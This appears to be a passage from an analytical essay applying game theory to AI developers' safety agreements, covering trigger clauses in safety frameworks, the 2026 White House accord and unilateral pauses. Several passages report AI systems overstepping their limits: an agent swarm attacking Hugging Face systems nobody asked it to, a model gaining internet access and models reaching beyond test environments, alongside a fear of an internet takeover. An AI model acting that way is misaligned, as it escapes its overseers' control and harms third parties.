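Suppose A has raced once and B's trigger strategy now requires B to race forever. Racing is B's best choice if it expects A to race, so the threat is credible in that narrow sense. But both firms will get 1 in every period when they could get 3, and they could fix this with a phone call in which they agree to cooperate again. If A expects B to agree to that, A loses nothing by cheating, and it can cheat again later.

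A plan for punishing defectors is renegotiation-proof if there is no point in the game, even after a breach, at which every party would prefer to drop what the plan requires and switch to another part of the same plan. Permanent racing fails this test because every party would prefer to return to full cooperation.

Two firms can pass this test with a different punishment. After A cheats, A must pace for one period while B races, and then both go back to pacing. B prefers this to forgiving A because it gets 5 during the punishment instead of 3. A gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating therefore gains A 2 immediately but loses it 3 in the next period, so A is deterred if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. A must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it races instead, it gets 1 rather than 0 in that period but delays the return to cooperation, so it will accept if δ is above 1/3.

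For the agreement to hold, the firms need a patience of at least 0.67, up from 0.5 with permanent racing. If their underlying discount factor is 0.9, the agreement holds only if the chance of a decisive lead in each period is at most 26 percent, down from 44 percent.

An AI company seems unlikely to accept this punishment, especially if it cheated because it feared falling behind. It would have to hold back its own research while a rival raced ahead. In the model, both firms return to where they started once the punishment period ends, but a real rival would keep what it learned during a year of unmatched progress.

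Young proposes a different punishment for an imagined consortium whose members share their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A violator would automatically lose access to the pool within 72 hours of a verified breach. This mostly spares the other members, because they go on sharing with each other. They also don't have to decide to impose the punishment, when they might lose their nerve, although they could still vote the violator back in. The larger problem is that pooled weights would help the weaker members catch up, which works against an agreement to slow down. Developers are also unlikely to give rivals their best models just to make this punishment possible.

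Some older treaties threaten to end cooperation altogether, and the threat seems to get milder as membership grows. FAO describes a North Pacific fisheries convention between the United States, Japan and Canada that lapses if any one of them withdraws. An agreement to control desert locusts, signed by Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan, ends when membership falls below three, unless the remaining two decide to continue. A locust agreement for the Near East has the same clause but 14 signatories, so eleven could leave without triggering it. FAO suggests that a harsher punishment might not have been credible with so many members. The sample is tiny, and FAO urges care in drawing inferences from such cases, but the pattern fits the prediction of renegotiation theory.

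### Small or shallow

With two firms, the punisher benefits from the punishment. This is harder to achieve with more firms, because each punisher also loses the benefit of the other punishers' restraint. Barrett (1994) analysed both a one-shot game and a repeated game with renegotiation-proof punishments, and large groups achieve little in either. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) revisited the question using a linear prisoner's dilemma, in which each extra cooperator adds the same benefit.

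In the linear case, suppose a firm that paces gives up c and adds b to the payoff of each of the n firms, including itself. If c is greater than b, a firm does better by racing, whatever the others do. If all n firms pace, each gets nb − c.

Now one firm cheats. As before, it must pace for one period while all the others race. Each of the others gets b from the violator's pacing and pays nothing. If they forgive the violator and go straight back to cooperating, each gets nb − c instead. They are willing to punish only if

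b ≥ nb − c, which rearranges to n ≤ 1 + c/b.

If pacing costs a firm three times the benefit it gets from its own pacing, c/b is 3 and the largest possible agreement has four firms. With five firms, and taking b as 1, each of the others would get 1 by punishing a violator and 2 by forgiving it, so a firm knows it would be forgiven and will cheat.

Impatience does not limit how many firms can join a safety agreement. Cheating gains a firm c − b now and loses it (n − 1)b in the next period, so it is not worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least (c − b)/((n − 1)b). When c/b is 3, four firms need a discount factor of 0.67, five need 0.5 and ten need only 0.22. In the price cartel, the required discount factor rose with membership. A larger membership in a safety agreement increases the threatened loss to the violator, but it also increases the loss to the firms that must carry out the punishment.

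A higher ratio of cost to benefit allows more members, but a high ratio also means that cooperation isn't worth much. When the condition for punishing holds, each firm's gain from full cooperation, nb − c, is at most b. If b is 1, four firms can sustain an agreement in which each bears a cost of 3 and receives a benefit of 4. For ten firms, the cost to each must be at least 9 for a benefit of 10, and for 200 firms, it must be at least 199 for a benefit of 200.

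Barrett draws this conclusion about countries. For some problems three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation, while for others 200 are few enough, but around 200 can cooperate only when the gains are small. In the linear example, three are too many if c/b is 1.5. Each would gain 1.5 from full cooperation, half of the total benefit it receives, so none would be willing to suspend cooperation to punish a defector.

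For AI, this unfortunately means that if slowing down together would do a great deal of good at modest cost, the ratio of c to b is low and only two or three developers can hold each other to the agreement. If developers settle for an agreement that matters less to them, each would lose less by suspending cooperation, so more of them can take part.

Barrett also found that it makes no difference whether countries feel bound by the treaties they sign. The linear example shows why. Suppose five developers always keep their word, so no signatory ever needs punishing, but each is free not to sign. If all five sign, each gets 2. If one stays out, the other four still gain by pacing together, so they continue and the outsider gets 4. But if only four sign and one withdraws, the remaining three would each give up 3 to gain 3. They would have no reason to continue, so the fourth firm stays in, and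 the agreement again has four members. Barrett concludes that the difficulty of deterring free-riders limits cooperation, and that enforcing compliance is a lesser problem.

### Letting only some firms punish

Barrett's limit depends on every country punishing a defector. Asheim, Froyn, Hovi and Menz (2006), in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, relaxed this assumption by dividing countries between two agreements. When a country breaks its agreement, only its partners in that agreement punish it, and members of the other agreement carry on cooperating. Froyn and Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, applied the idea within a single treaty and found that every country can take part if only some punish a breach.

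Take five developers with b = 1 and c = 3, which is one developer too many under Barrett's rule. Suppose that after a breach only three of the other four race for a period, while the violator and the fourth firm pace. These are the payoffs for that period:

| | Nobody punishes | All four others race | Three of the others race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Each punisher | – | 1 | 2 |
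| Firm that does not punish | 2 | – | −1 |

If all four punish, each gets 1 and would rather forgive and get 2. If three punish, each gets 2, the same as it would get by forgiving, so by the usual convention for ties it punishes. The violator gains 2 by cheating and then loses 3 compared with cooperation, so the threat deters it if δ ≥ 2/3. An agreement among all five can therefore last.

The improvement is larger with ten developers. If everyone has to punish a defector, four can cooperate and each signatory gets 1. If there are two agreements of four firms each, with punishment only inside each agreement, eight can cooperate and each signatory gets 5. Separate American and Chinese agreements would fit this design quite well, since rivals in the same country may find it easier to respond to each other than to a company abroad.

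In the five-firm example, the punishment also hurts the firm that neither broke the agreement nor punishes the violator. It gets −1, the same as the violator, because it keeps paying for safety while the three punishers stop. It accepts this only because it would be punished if it raced. One firm has to take this role after every breach, and each will argue that it should be another firm. The violator and this firm would both prefer to call off the punishment, and the three punishers are exactly indifferent, so a small side payment or a little pressure could end it.

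The design also has to cover firms that never signed. If the other four pace without the fifth, the fifth gets a payoff of 4 by staying out and 2 by joining. For full participation to last, three firms must treat a refusal to join as a breach and race until the fifth joins. This policy is much more aggressive than punishing a company for breaking its own promise, and it would be hard to defend publicly as a safety measure.

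The reply shows that Barrett's limit of four isn't a hard ceiling when c/b is 3, but it doesn't remove the problem behind the limit. Its solution depends on choosing the number of punishers precisely, and nobody knows the costs and benefits of pacing anywhere near well enough to do that for real companies.

### Trigger clauses in developers' own safety frameworks

Some developers have already written down what they may do if a rival is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires for a type of dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its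 own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause as a response to changes at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it a day later. The framework also takes rivals into account in a less noticeable way. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. Only the clause requires OpenAI to announce a change and stay ahead of the rival.

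The clause is a weak trigger strategy. A punishment works by making the violator worse off, but OpenAI promises that its response will not add much to the danger everyone faces. The remaining penalty is commercial, since a rival that takes fewer precautions loses some of the cost advantage it gained by doing so. That loss could still matter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring OpenAI now requires for its most capable training runs adds about 20 percent to the computing they need. But a rival that expects OpenAI to stay more protective also expects to keep part of its advantage, so the clause does more to protect OpenAI from being the only careful firm than to deter anyone else.

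The requirement to stay above the rival at least limits how far safeguards can fall. If every developer had the same clause, one careless release could allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above the careless firm's level, but no further. However, the clause doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards if the rival improves, whereas a good punishment ends once the violator has made amends.

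OpenAI may not keep this wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. By then, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing framework on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. Later that month it was working on a new framework to codify its training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

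Anthropic's policy of July 2026 includes two promises to delay, both about models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

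Neither promise to delay applies when a competitor is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards. This exception is the part of a trigger strategy in which a firm races, and one careless competitor is enough to activate it. If four competitors each have an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, there is only a 41 percent chance that all four do. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they meet it, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information. A competitor that is safe but secretive therefore releases Anthropic from the promise just as a careless one does. If every developer adopted only this condition, each could end up waiting for proof that the others had acted first.

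The idea predates 2026. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote from the 2024 version about a competitor that passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee writing in a personal capacity points out that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. In 2026, Anthropic moved this condition from the caveats into the commitment itself.

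thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gave the harshest reading of the change, which was that Anthropic would no longer rule out releasing a potentially unsafe model if someone else had done so first. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. That answers the suggestion that it intends to race, but competitors can't rely on Anthropic to pause just because it is free to do so.

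Google DeepMind has the same concern, and Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some protections reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. That passage explains why a competitor's conduct matters but doesn't set a rule for how Google DeepMind will respond to it.

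These clauses differ from the trigger strategies in game theory because each company wrote its own conditions, and no competitor has agreed on what counts as a breach or what should follow. Two firms with such clauses could each sincerely conclude that the other had defected first. GovAI worried in early 2026 that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. In a trigger strategy, only a breach sets off the response, but here one company's announcement that its restraint had become conditional might be enough.

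## Broad but shallow agreements among AI developers

Developers who cannot hold one another to a demanding agreement can still make an easier one. The less an agreement requires of each firm, the less a firm gains by cheating or staying out, so more firms will sign. Most of the promises AI developers have made to one another since 2023 are of this easier kind. The value of such an agreement depends on how much the firms weaken its requirements to gain each extra signature, and on whether the remaining requirements have any substance.

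### Trading depth for members

In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett studied the trade-off between how many countries join a treaty and how much it requires of them. In his earlier models, requiring deep emissions cuts keeps many countries out. Here he considered treaties that every country would join, and how much they could require. He found that a broad treaty with modest cuts can leave countries better off in total than a narrow one with deep cuts. Finus and Maus found something similar in *Modesty May Pay!* (2008). In their model, signatories count only a fraction of the benefit that their cuts bring to one another. A lower fraction means each country cuts less but more countries join, and the extra members can more than make up for the smaller cuts.

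In the simple model of identical developers, each unit of safety effort is worth 1 to every firm, q units cost a firm q²/2, and a firm outside any agreement does 1 unit. If k firms sign and maximize their combined payoff, each does k units. If they instead agree to do only a fraction a of that, each does ak units, and if one then leaves, the others each do a(k − 1).

A firm that leaves drops from ak units to 1, which saves it (a²k² − 1)/2. The world loses ak − 1 units of that firm's effort, and each of the k − 1 others cuts back by a. The lost safety is therefore worth a(2k − 1) − 1 to the firm that left. Every firm stays if

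(a²k² − 1)/2 ≤ a(2k − 1) − 1.

When a is 1, this is the condition that limits an agreement to three firms. For a larger group, the biggest fraction that keeps everyone in is

a = [2k − 1 + √((3k − 1)(k − 1))] / k².

With five firms this comes to 0.66, so each firm does 3.3 units instead of the optimal 5. The table compares two agreements, the deepest one that every firm will sign and one among three firms that aim for their best joint result.

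| Developers | Effort by each firm if all sign | Share of the possible gain if all sign | Share if only three sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 93% | 67% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 82% | 45% |
| 10 | 3.5 | 48% | 12% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 26% | 3% |

Each firm's effort hardly changes with the size of the industry. It never exceeds about 3.7 units, and each member of a three-firm agreement already does 3. The broad agreement is shallow only compared with what would be best for everyone, because its signatories still do more than three times what they would have done alone. Under an agreement that changes nobody's behaviour, each firm's effort is far below the 3.7-unit limit.

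The exact figures depend on the model's formulas, and the limit is easy to overshoot. If five firms settle on 70 percent of the best joint effort instead of 66 percent, one of them gains by leaving. Real negotiators don't know the costs and benefits that precisely, so it would be safer to aim lower. At 50 percent, the five firms still get 61 percent of the possible gain.

Amodei seems to reason along these lines about agreements between governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks the most feasible agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rivals to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. But he also argues that a country would lose little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that this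 might make AI much safer. In the simple model he is right, because each unit of effort requires a bigger sacrifice than the one before. In a real race, the first few months of delay could be the biggest sacrifice if they made a developer lose its place at the front.

### What would the company have done anyway?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that negotiators can get a good compliance record by asking for very little. A treaty that requires little also doesn't need penalties, so compliance with it is poor evidence that countries would keep a demanding treaty that had none.

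The objection implies that a safety agreement should be judged by what each signatory did that it would not have done otherwise. A compliance score does not measure this. Suppose two developers promise to let outsiders test their models. The first already does so and scores 100 percent, although the agreement changed nothing it does. The second had never done so and keeps half of its promise. It scores 50 percent, but the agreement's entire effect is the testing it newly allows.

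Nobody can observe what a signatory would have done if it hadn't signed, but other evidence can suggest whether the agreement changed its behavior. A practice that a company adopted before signing can't be a result of the agreement. If several companies adopt a practice just before an agreed deadline, the agreement probably contributed. It also helps to know whether comparable companies that never signed did the same thing, and whether the company had to give anything up to keep its promise.

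The table applies this test to five agreements. The depth column is a judgement and much rougher than the others.

| Agreement | Participation | Depth | Monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies | Low for the leaders | Companies' own disclosures | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies, some of them Chinese | High on paper, but each company sets its own limits | Published safety frameworks | None |
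| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | 6 companies | Unknown | None that outsiders can see | None announced |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | 6 companies, one of them a chipmaker | Low, with some new duties for laggards | Outside auditors who report to the company's board | None |
| Paris Call (2026) | 10 companies and 6 countries | Low | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |

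### Promises made from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have employees and outsiders test their models before release, protect the weights from theft, and publish what the models can and cannot do. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

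Much of this was already normal practice for the leading developers. For instance, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 for dangers before releasing it in March 2023, four months before promising to do such testing.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

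The White House commitments required little, yet the average company couldn't show that it had kept much more than half of them. That is well short of the near-perfect compliance that Downs and colleagues warned about. The scores may understate what the companies did, because a company that protects its weights well and says nothing about it gets a zero. But a rival, like the researchers, could not tell a secretive company from a negligent one, so it would not know whether to respond.

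At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

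On paper, this is the deepest promise any large group of developers has made, because it covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them. A company that dislikes the consequences of reaching a threshold can set it high or, as Anthropic did in February 2026, rewrite its framework.

The Seoul commitments still do better on the depth test than their vague wording suggests. Twelve of the 20 signatories published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the summit, so the promise to publish required nothing new of them. The other nine, including Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, published afterwards, most of them around the February 2025 deadline. Some might have published anyway, but the timing suggests that the agreement prompted companies that had been behind to publish.

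The frameworks the companies published were thin. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52 percent. Nobody had agreed in Seoul to meet these demanding criteria, so a low score isn't a breach. But the scores do suggest that companies can keep a promise to publish a framework without changing much about how they manage risk.

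Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

Information sharing has an advantage over the other agreements because members can withhold warnings from a company that stops sending them. They can do this immediately and with little loss to themselves, and it hurts mainly the company that stopped. The agreement could therefore last a long time without an enforcer. It could last even if members share very little, since outsiders can't see how many warnings they exchange or whether they hold back the embarrassing ones.

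### From pacing to auditing in September 2026

None of these agreements covered how fast developers improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow down. He argued that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He also pointed to the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

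Amodei proposed three steps, which differ mainly in who has to agree to them:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some forms of this would need government support for legal reasons.
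3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He did not propose a halt. He thought an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well.

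The heads of the other leading laboratories agreed with the essay within nine hours of its publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Ninety minutes later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers need to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

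These endorsements had very wide participation but almost no depth, since none of the three named a speed, a date or a model that his company would hold back. Altman went further on outside evaluators, calling them a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would follow suit, ABC News reported. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before acting on safety.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to cooperate before Amodei's essay. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three were considering a self-regulatory body. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without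 government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A group of three is about the size that the simplest coalition model predicts, although these companies also had ordinary reasons to start with each other. A small group can require more of its members, so the standards this body sets could demand more than any agreement the larger groups have signed.

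The larger group met at the White House on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with President Trump. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking other systems
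- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already implemented several of these practices. The leading laboratories all had internal controls, though OpenAI's had failed to keep the model behind the Hugging Face breach off the internet. Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators 17 days before the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Companies in that position had good reason to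 improve their controls with or without an accord. If the accord has any depth, it is probably because it requires changes at companies that had no outside auditor or board committee.

The accord is also weak as a self-enforcing agreement. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so a signatory has no regular way to learn that another has broken its commitments. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

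The accord covers audits and doesn't limit the pace of AI development, although four of the signatories' leaders had backed a slower pace two and a half weeks before they signed it. One explanation, from the theory, is that a larger group settles for less. A simpler, political explanation is that Trump was unlikely to host a ceremony for a slowdown. Claims Journal reported that he had dismissed the fears behind it as "a hoax" on 14 September. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

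The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company can therefore skip any test it considers inappropriate and still comply. The agreement to share alerts is more promising, because a company either sends an alert or does not.

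### Pauses that no agreement required

The largest sacrifices of 2026 came from companies acting alone. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's president signed the White House accord during this second pause, which went well beyond anything in the accord.

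These pauses set developers back, but they provide little evidence about cooperation. A developer that has just lost control of a model has its own reasons to stop and find out why, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI resumed after changing its safeguards, and it did not ask anyone else to stop.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

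The 14-day wait targets the feedback loop Amodei had warned about in September, in which each model helps build the next. If a developer finished a new frontier model every ten weeks, its capabilities researchers would spend a fifth of their time using the previous one. Safety researchers can still use the new model immediately, which should help them keep up.

The six-week delay probably does little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect is small partly because rivals keep training, which is unavoidable when a company slows down alone. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research. The estimate is a model's output and could be well off, but it illustrates why a developer would want others to slow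 down too. If every leading developer joined the delay, each week that a firm waited would postpone dangerous capabilities by much more.

A unilateral pause has no depth, because the company chose it without an agreement. This makes later agreements harder to judge. If Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks on its own, and its rivals then all signed a promise to do the same, the promise would be deep for the rivals but would have no depth for Anthropic, even though Anthropic acted first.

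### The race to the top

Amodei thinks safety practices spread through a "race to the top", in which a company that behaves responsibly makes its rivals want to match it. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee all the companies. The strongest effect may be on recruitment. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the press.

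The two-firm table can show how strong this effect has to be. Each firm gets 3 if both pace and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose recruits and customers worth r move from the less careful firm to the more careful one. A firm that paces alone then gets r, and a firm that races alone gets 5 − r.

If its rival is racing, a firm does better by pacing when r is more than 1. If its rival is pacing, a firm does better by also pacing when 5 − r is less than 3, that is, when r is more than 2. When r is between 1 and 2, one firm is willing to pace, but its rival then does better by racing. The careful firm gets some reward for its care, but there is no race to the top.

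Practices spread more easily when they require little sacrifice. If skipping an outside audit would raise a firm's payoff only from 3 to 3.5, then r needs to be just over 0.5 to make the firm match its rival. This fits the record fairly well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. OpenAI also promised within days to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and had agreements with four outside organisations by mid-November. Slowing down requires a much larger sacrifice, and rivals' behaviour has sometimes led firms away from it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause, partly because of what its competitors were doing.

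Amodei also concedes that a careful company speeds up the whole field when it builds more capable models to stay in the lead. The race to the top works best with such a company in the lead, because it then has more influence over the others. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but an outsider can't easily check this because nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

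### Do shallow agreements get deeper?

The most hopeful view of the shallow agreements is that they establish procedures that deeper ones could use. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and update their standards, and wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. A company that already has outside auditors could also let them check whether it is complying with a limit on training speed. Negotiators could then debate the limit without first inventing a way to check it.

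A broad but shallow agreement has led to a deeper one before. In 1985 countries signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to do research and share information but did not require specific cuts. Two years later they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them. Nearly every country also joined the 1992 climate convention, which had a similar design, but global emissions kept rising for decades. The ozone cuts cost little relative to their benefits, at least for the United States. A shallow first agreement probably does little unless the parties already have good reason to go further.

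So far the developers' agreements haven't become steadily deeper. The Seoul signatories promised in 2024 not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The four layers of the 2026 accord include no such promise, although five of its six signatories had also signed in Seoul. The accord did add outside audits and board oversight, which could make the signatories' other promises easier to believe.

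A more sceptical view, that the developers have reached the limit the theory predicts, is partly convincing. Barrett found that in repeated games large groups can hold together only when cooperation gains them little, and the large AI agreements do seem to gain little. But in the simple coalition model, a handful of developers can do far more than they would alone. If that model is roughly right, the agreements of 2023 to 2026 stopped well short of the limit. The absence of monitoring may explain more of this shortfall than the number of signatories does, because a firm has little reason to make a demanding promise when it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

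Critics also suspect the companies make these promises to avert regulation. The essay and its endorsements came 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress wanted to act on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

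The accord fits this suspicion best. Basu writes that it made industry self-regulation the government's response to a series of safety failures, and Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A government that doesn't want to regulate the industry can cite the accord whenever someone proposes a law.

The suspicion fits Anthropic less well. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits and mandatory outside evaluators, and Anthropic then took the proposal's first steps voluntarily. This partly answers Sacks's dare, although a six-week delay is a smaller sacrifice than the slowdown Amodei had called for. OpenAI also said it would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, but it risked little by saying so in September, when Claims Journal rated the chances of any bill passing that year as slim.

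A company that wants to avoid a harsh law can still keep its promises. The threat of regulation may make an agreement deeper, because a developer that expects Congress to act if the industry fails has something to lose by cheating. That benefit lasts only as long as the threat does. If legislators see a shallow agreement and conclude that the problem is under control, its signatories no longer face one of the few penalties for cheating.

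## How a shared catastrophe changes the incentive to defect

In the simple coalition model, each unit of safety effort makes every firm slightly safer, so a firm that cheats gives up only a little safety. But an AI disaster could end every developer's profits at once, including those of the firm that cheated. If racing makes such a disaster likely enough, a firm may want to hold back for its own sake, provided the others do too.

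### From a dilemma to a coordination game

Cutting the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 turned the two-firm table from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each firm prefers to match its rival. Pacing together and racing together are both Nash equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing together, so assurance that the other will pace matters more than punishment for racing. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

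*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, works out how much risk it takes to turn one game into the other. Two parties each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gains W if it keeps control of the AI. With probability p it loses control, and both parties lose D. A party that expects its rival to refrain therefore compares 0 with

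(1 − p)W − pD,

and it prefers to refrain when p is more than W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to exceed 50 percent. If disaster is 9 times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

A government, or the people who run a company, may well think disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. A firm that cares only about profit probably won't, because the most it can lose is its own value. If winning would triple that value, the gain from winning (W) is twice the loss from disaster (D), and the firm would prefer restraint only if the risk of disaster exceeded 67 percent.

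This condition doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. That matters only to a party that expects its rival to build, and such a party will build too unless disaster is certain, because the rival would create the danger anyway and building offers a chance of winning. A high risk therefore adds a safe equilibrium without removing the dangerous one. This assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. If the loser's could too, a party might refrain even if its rival builds when the risk is high.

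*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe threatens both sides whoever builds first, so it cancels out of each side's calculation and leaves only the fear of coming second. This reasoning holds for a firm that thinks the race will go on without it, but not for a firm whose restraint would persuade its rivals to stop. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

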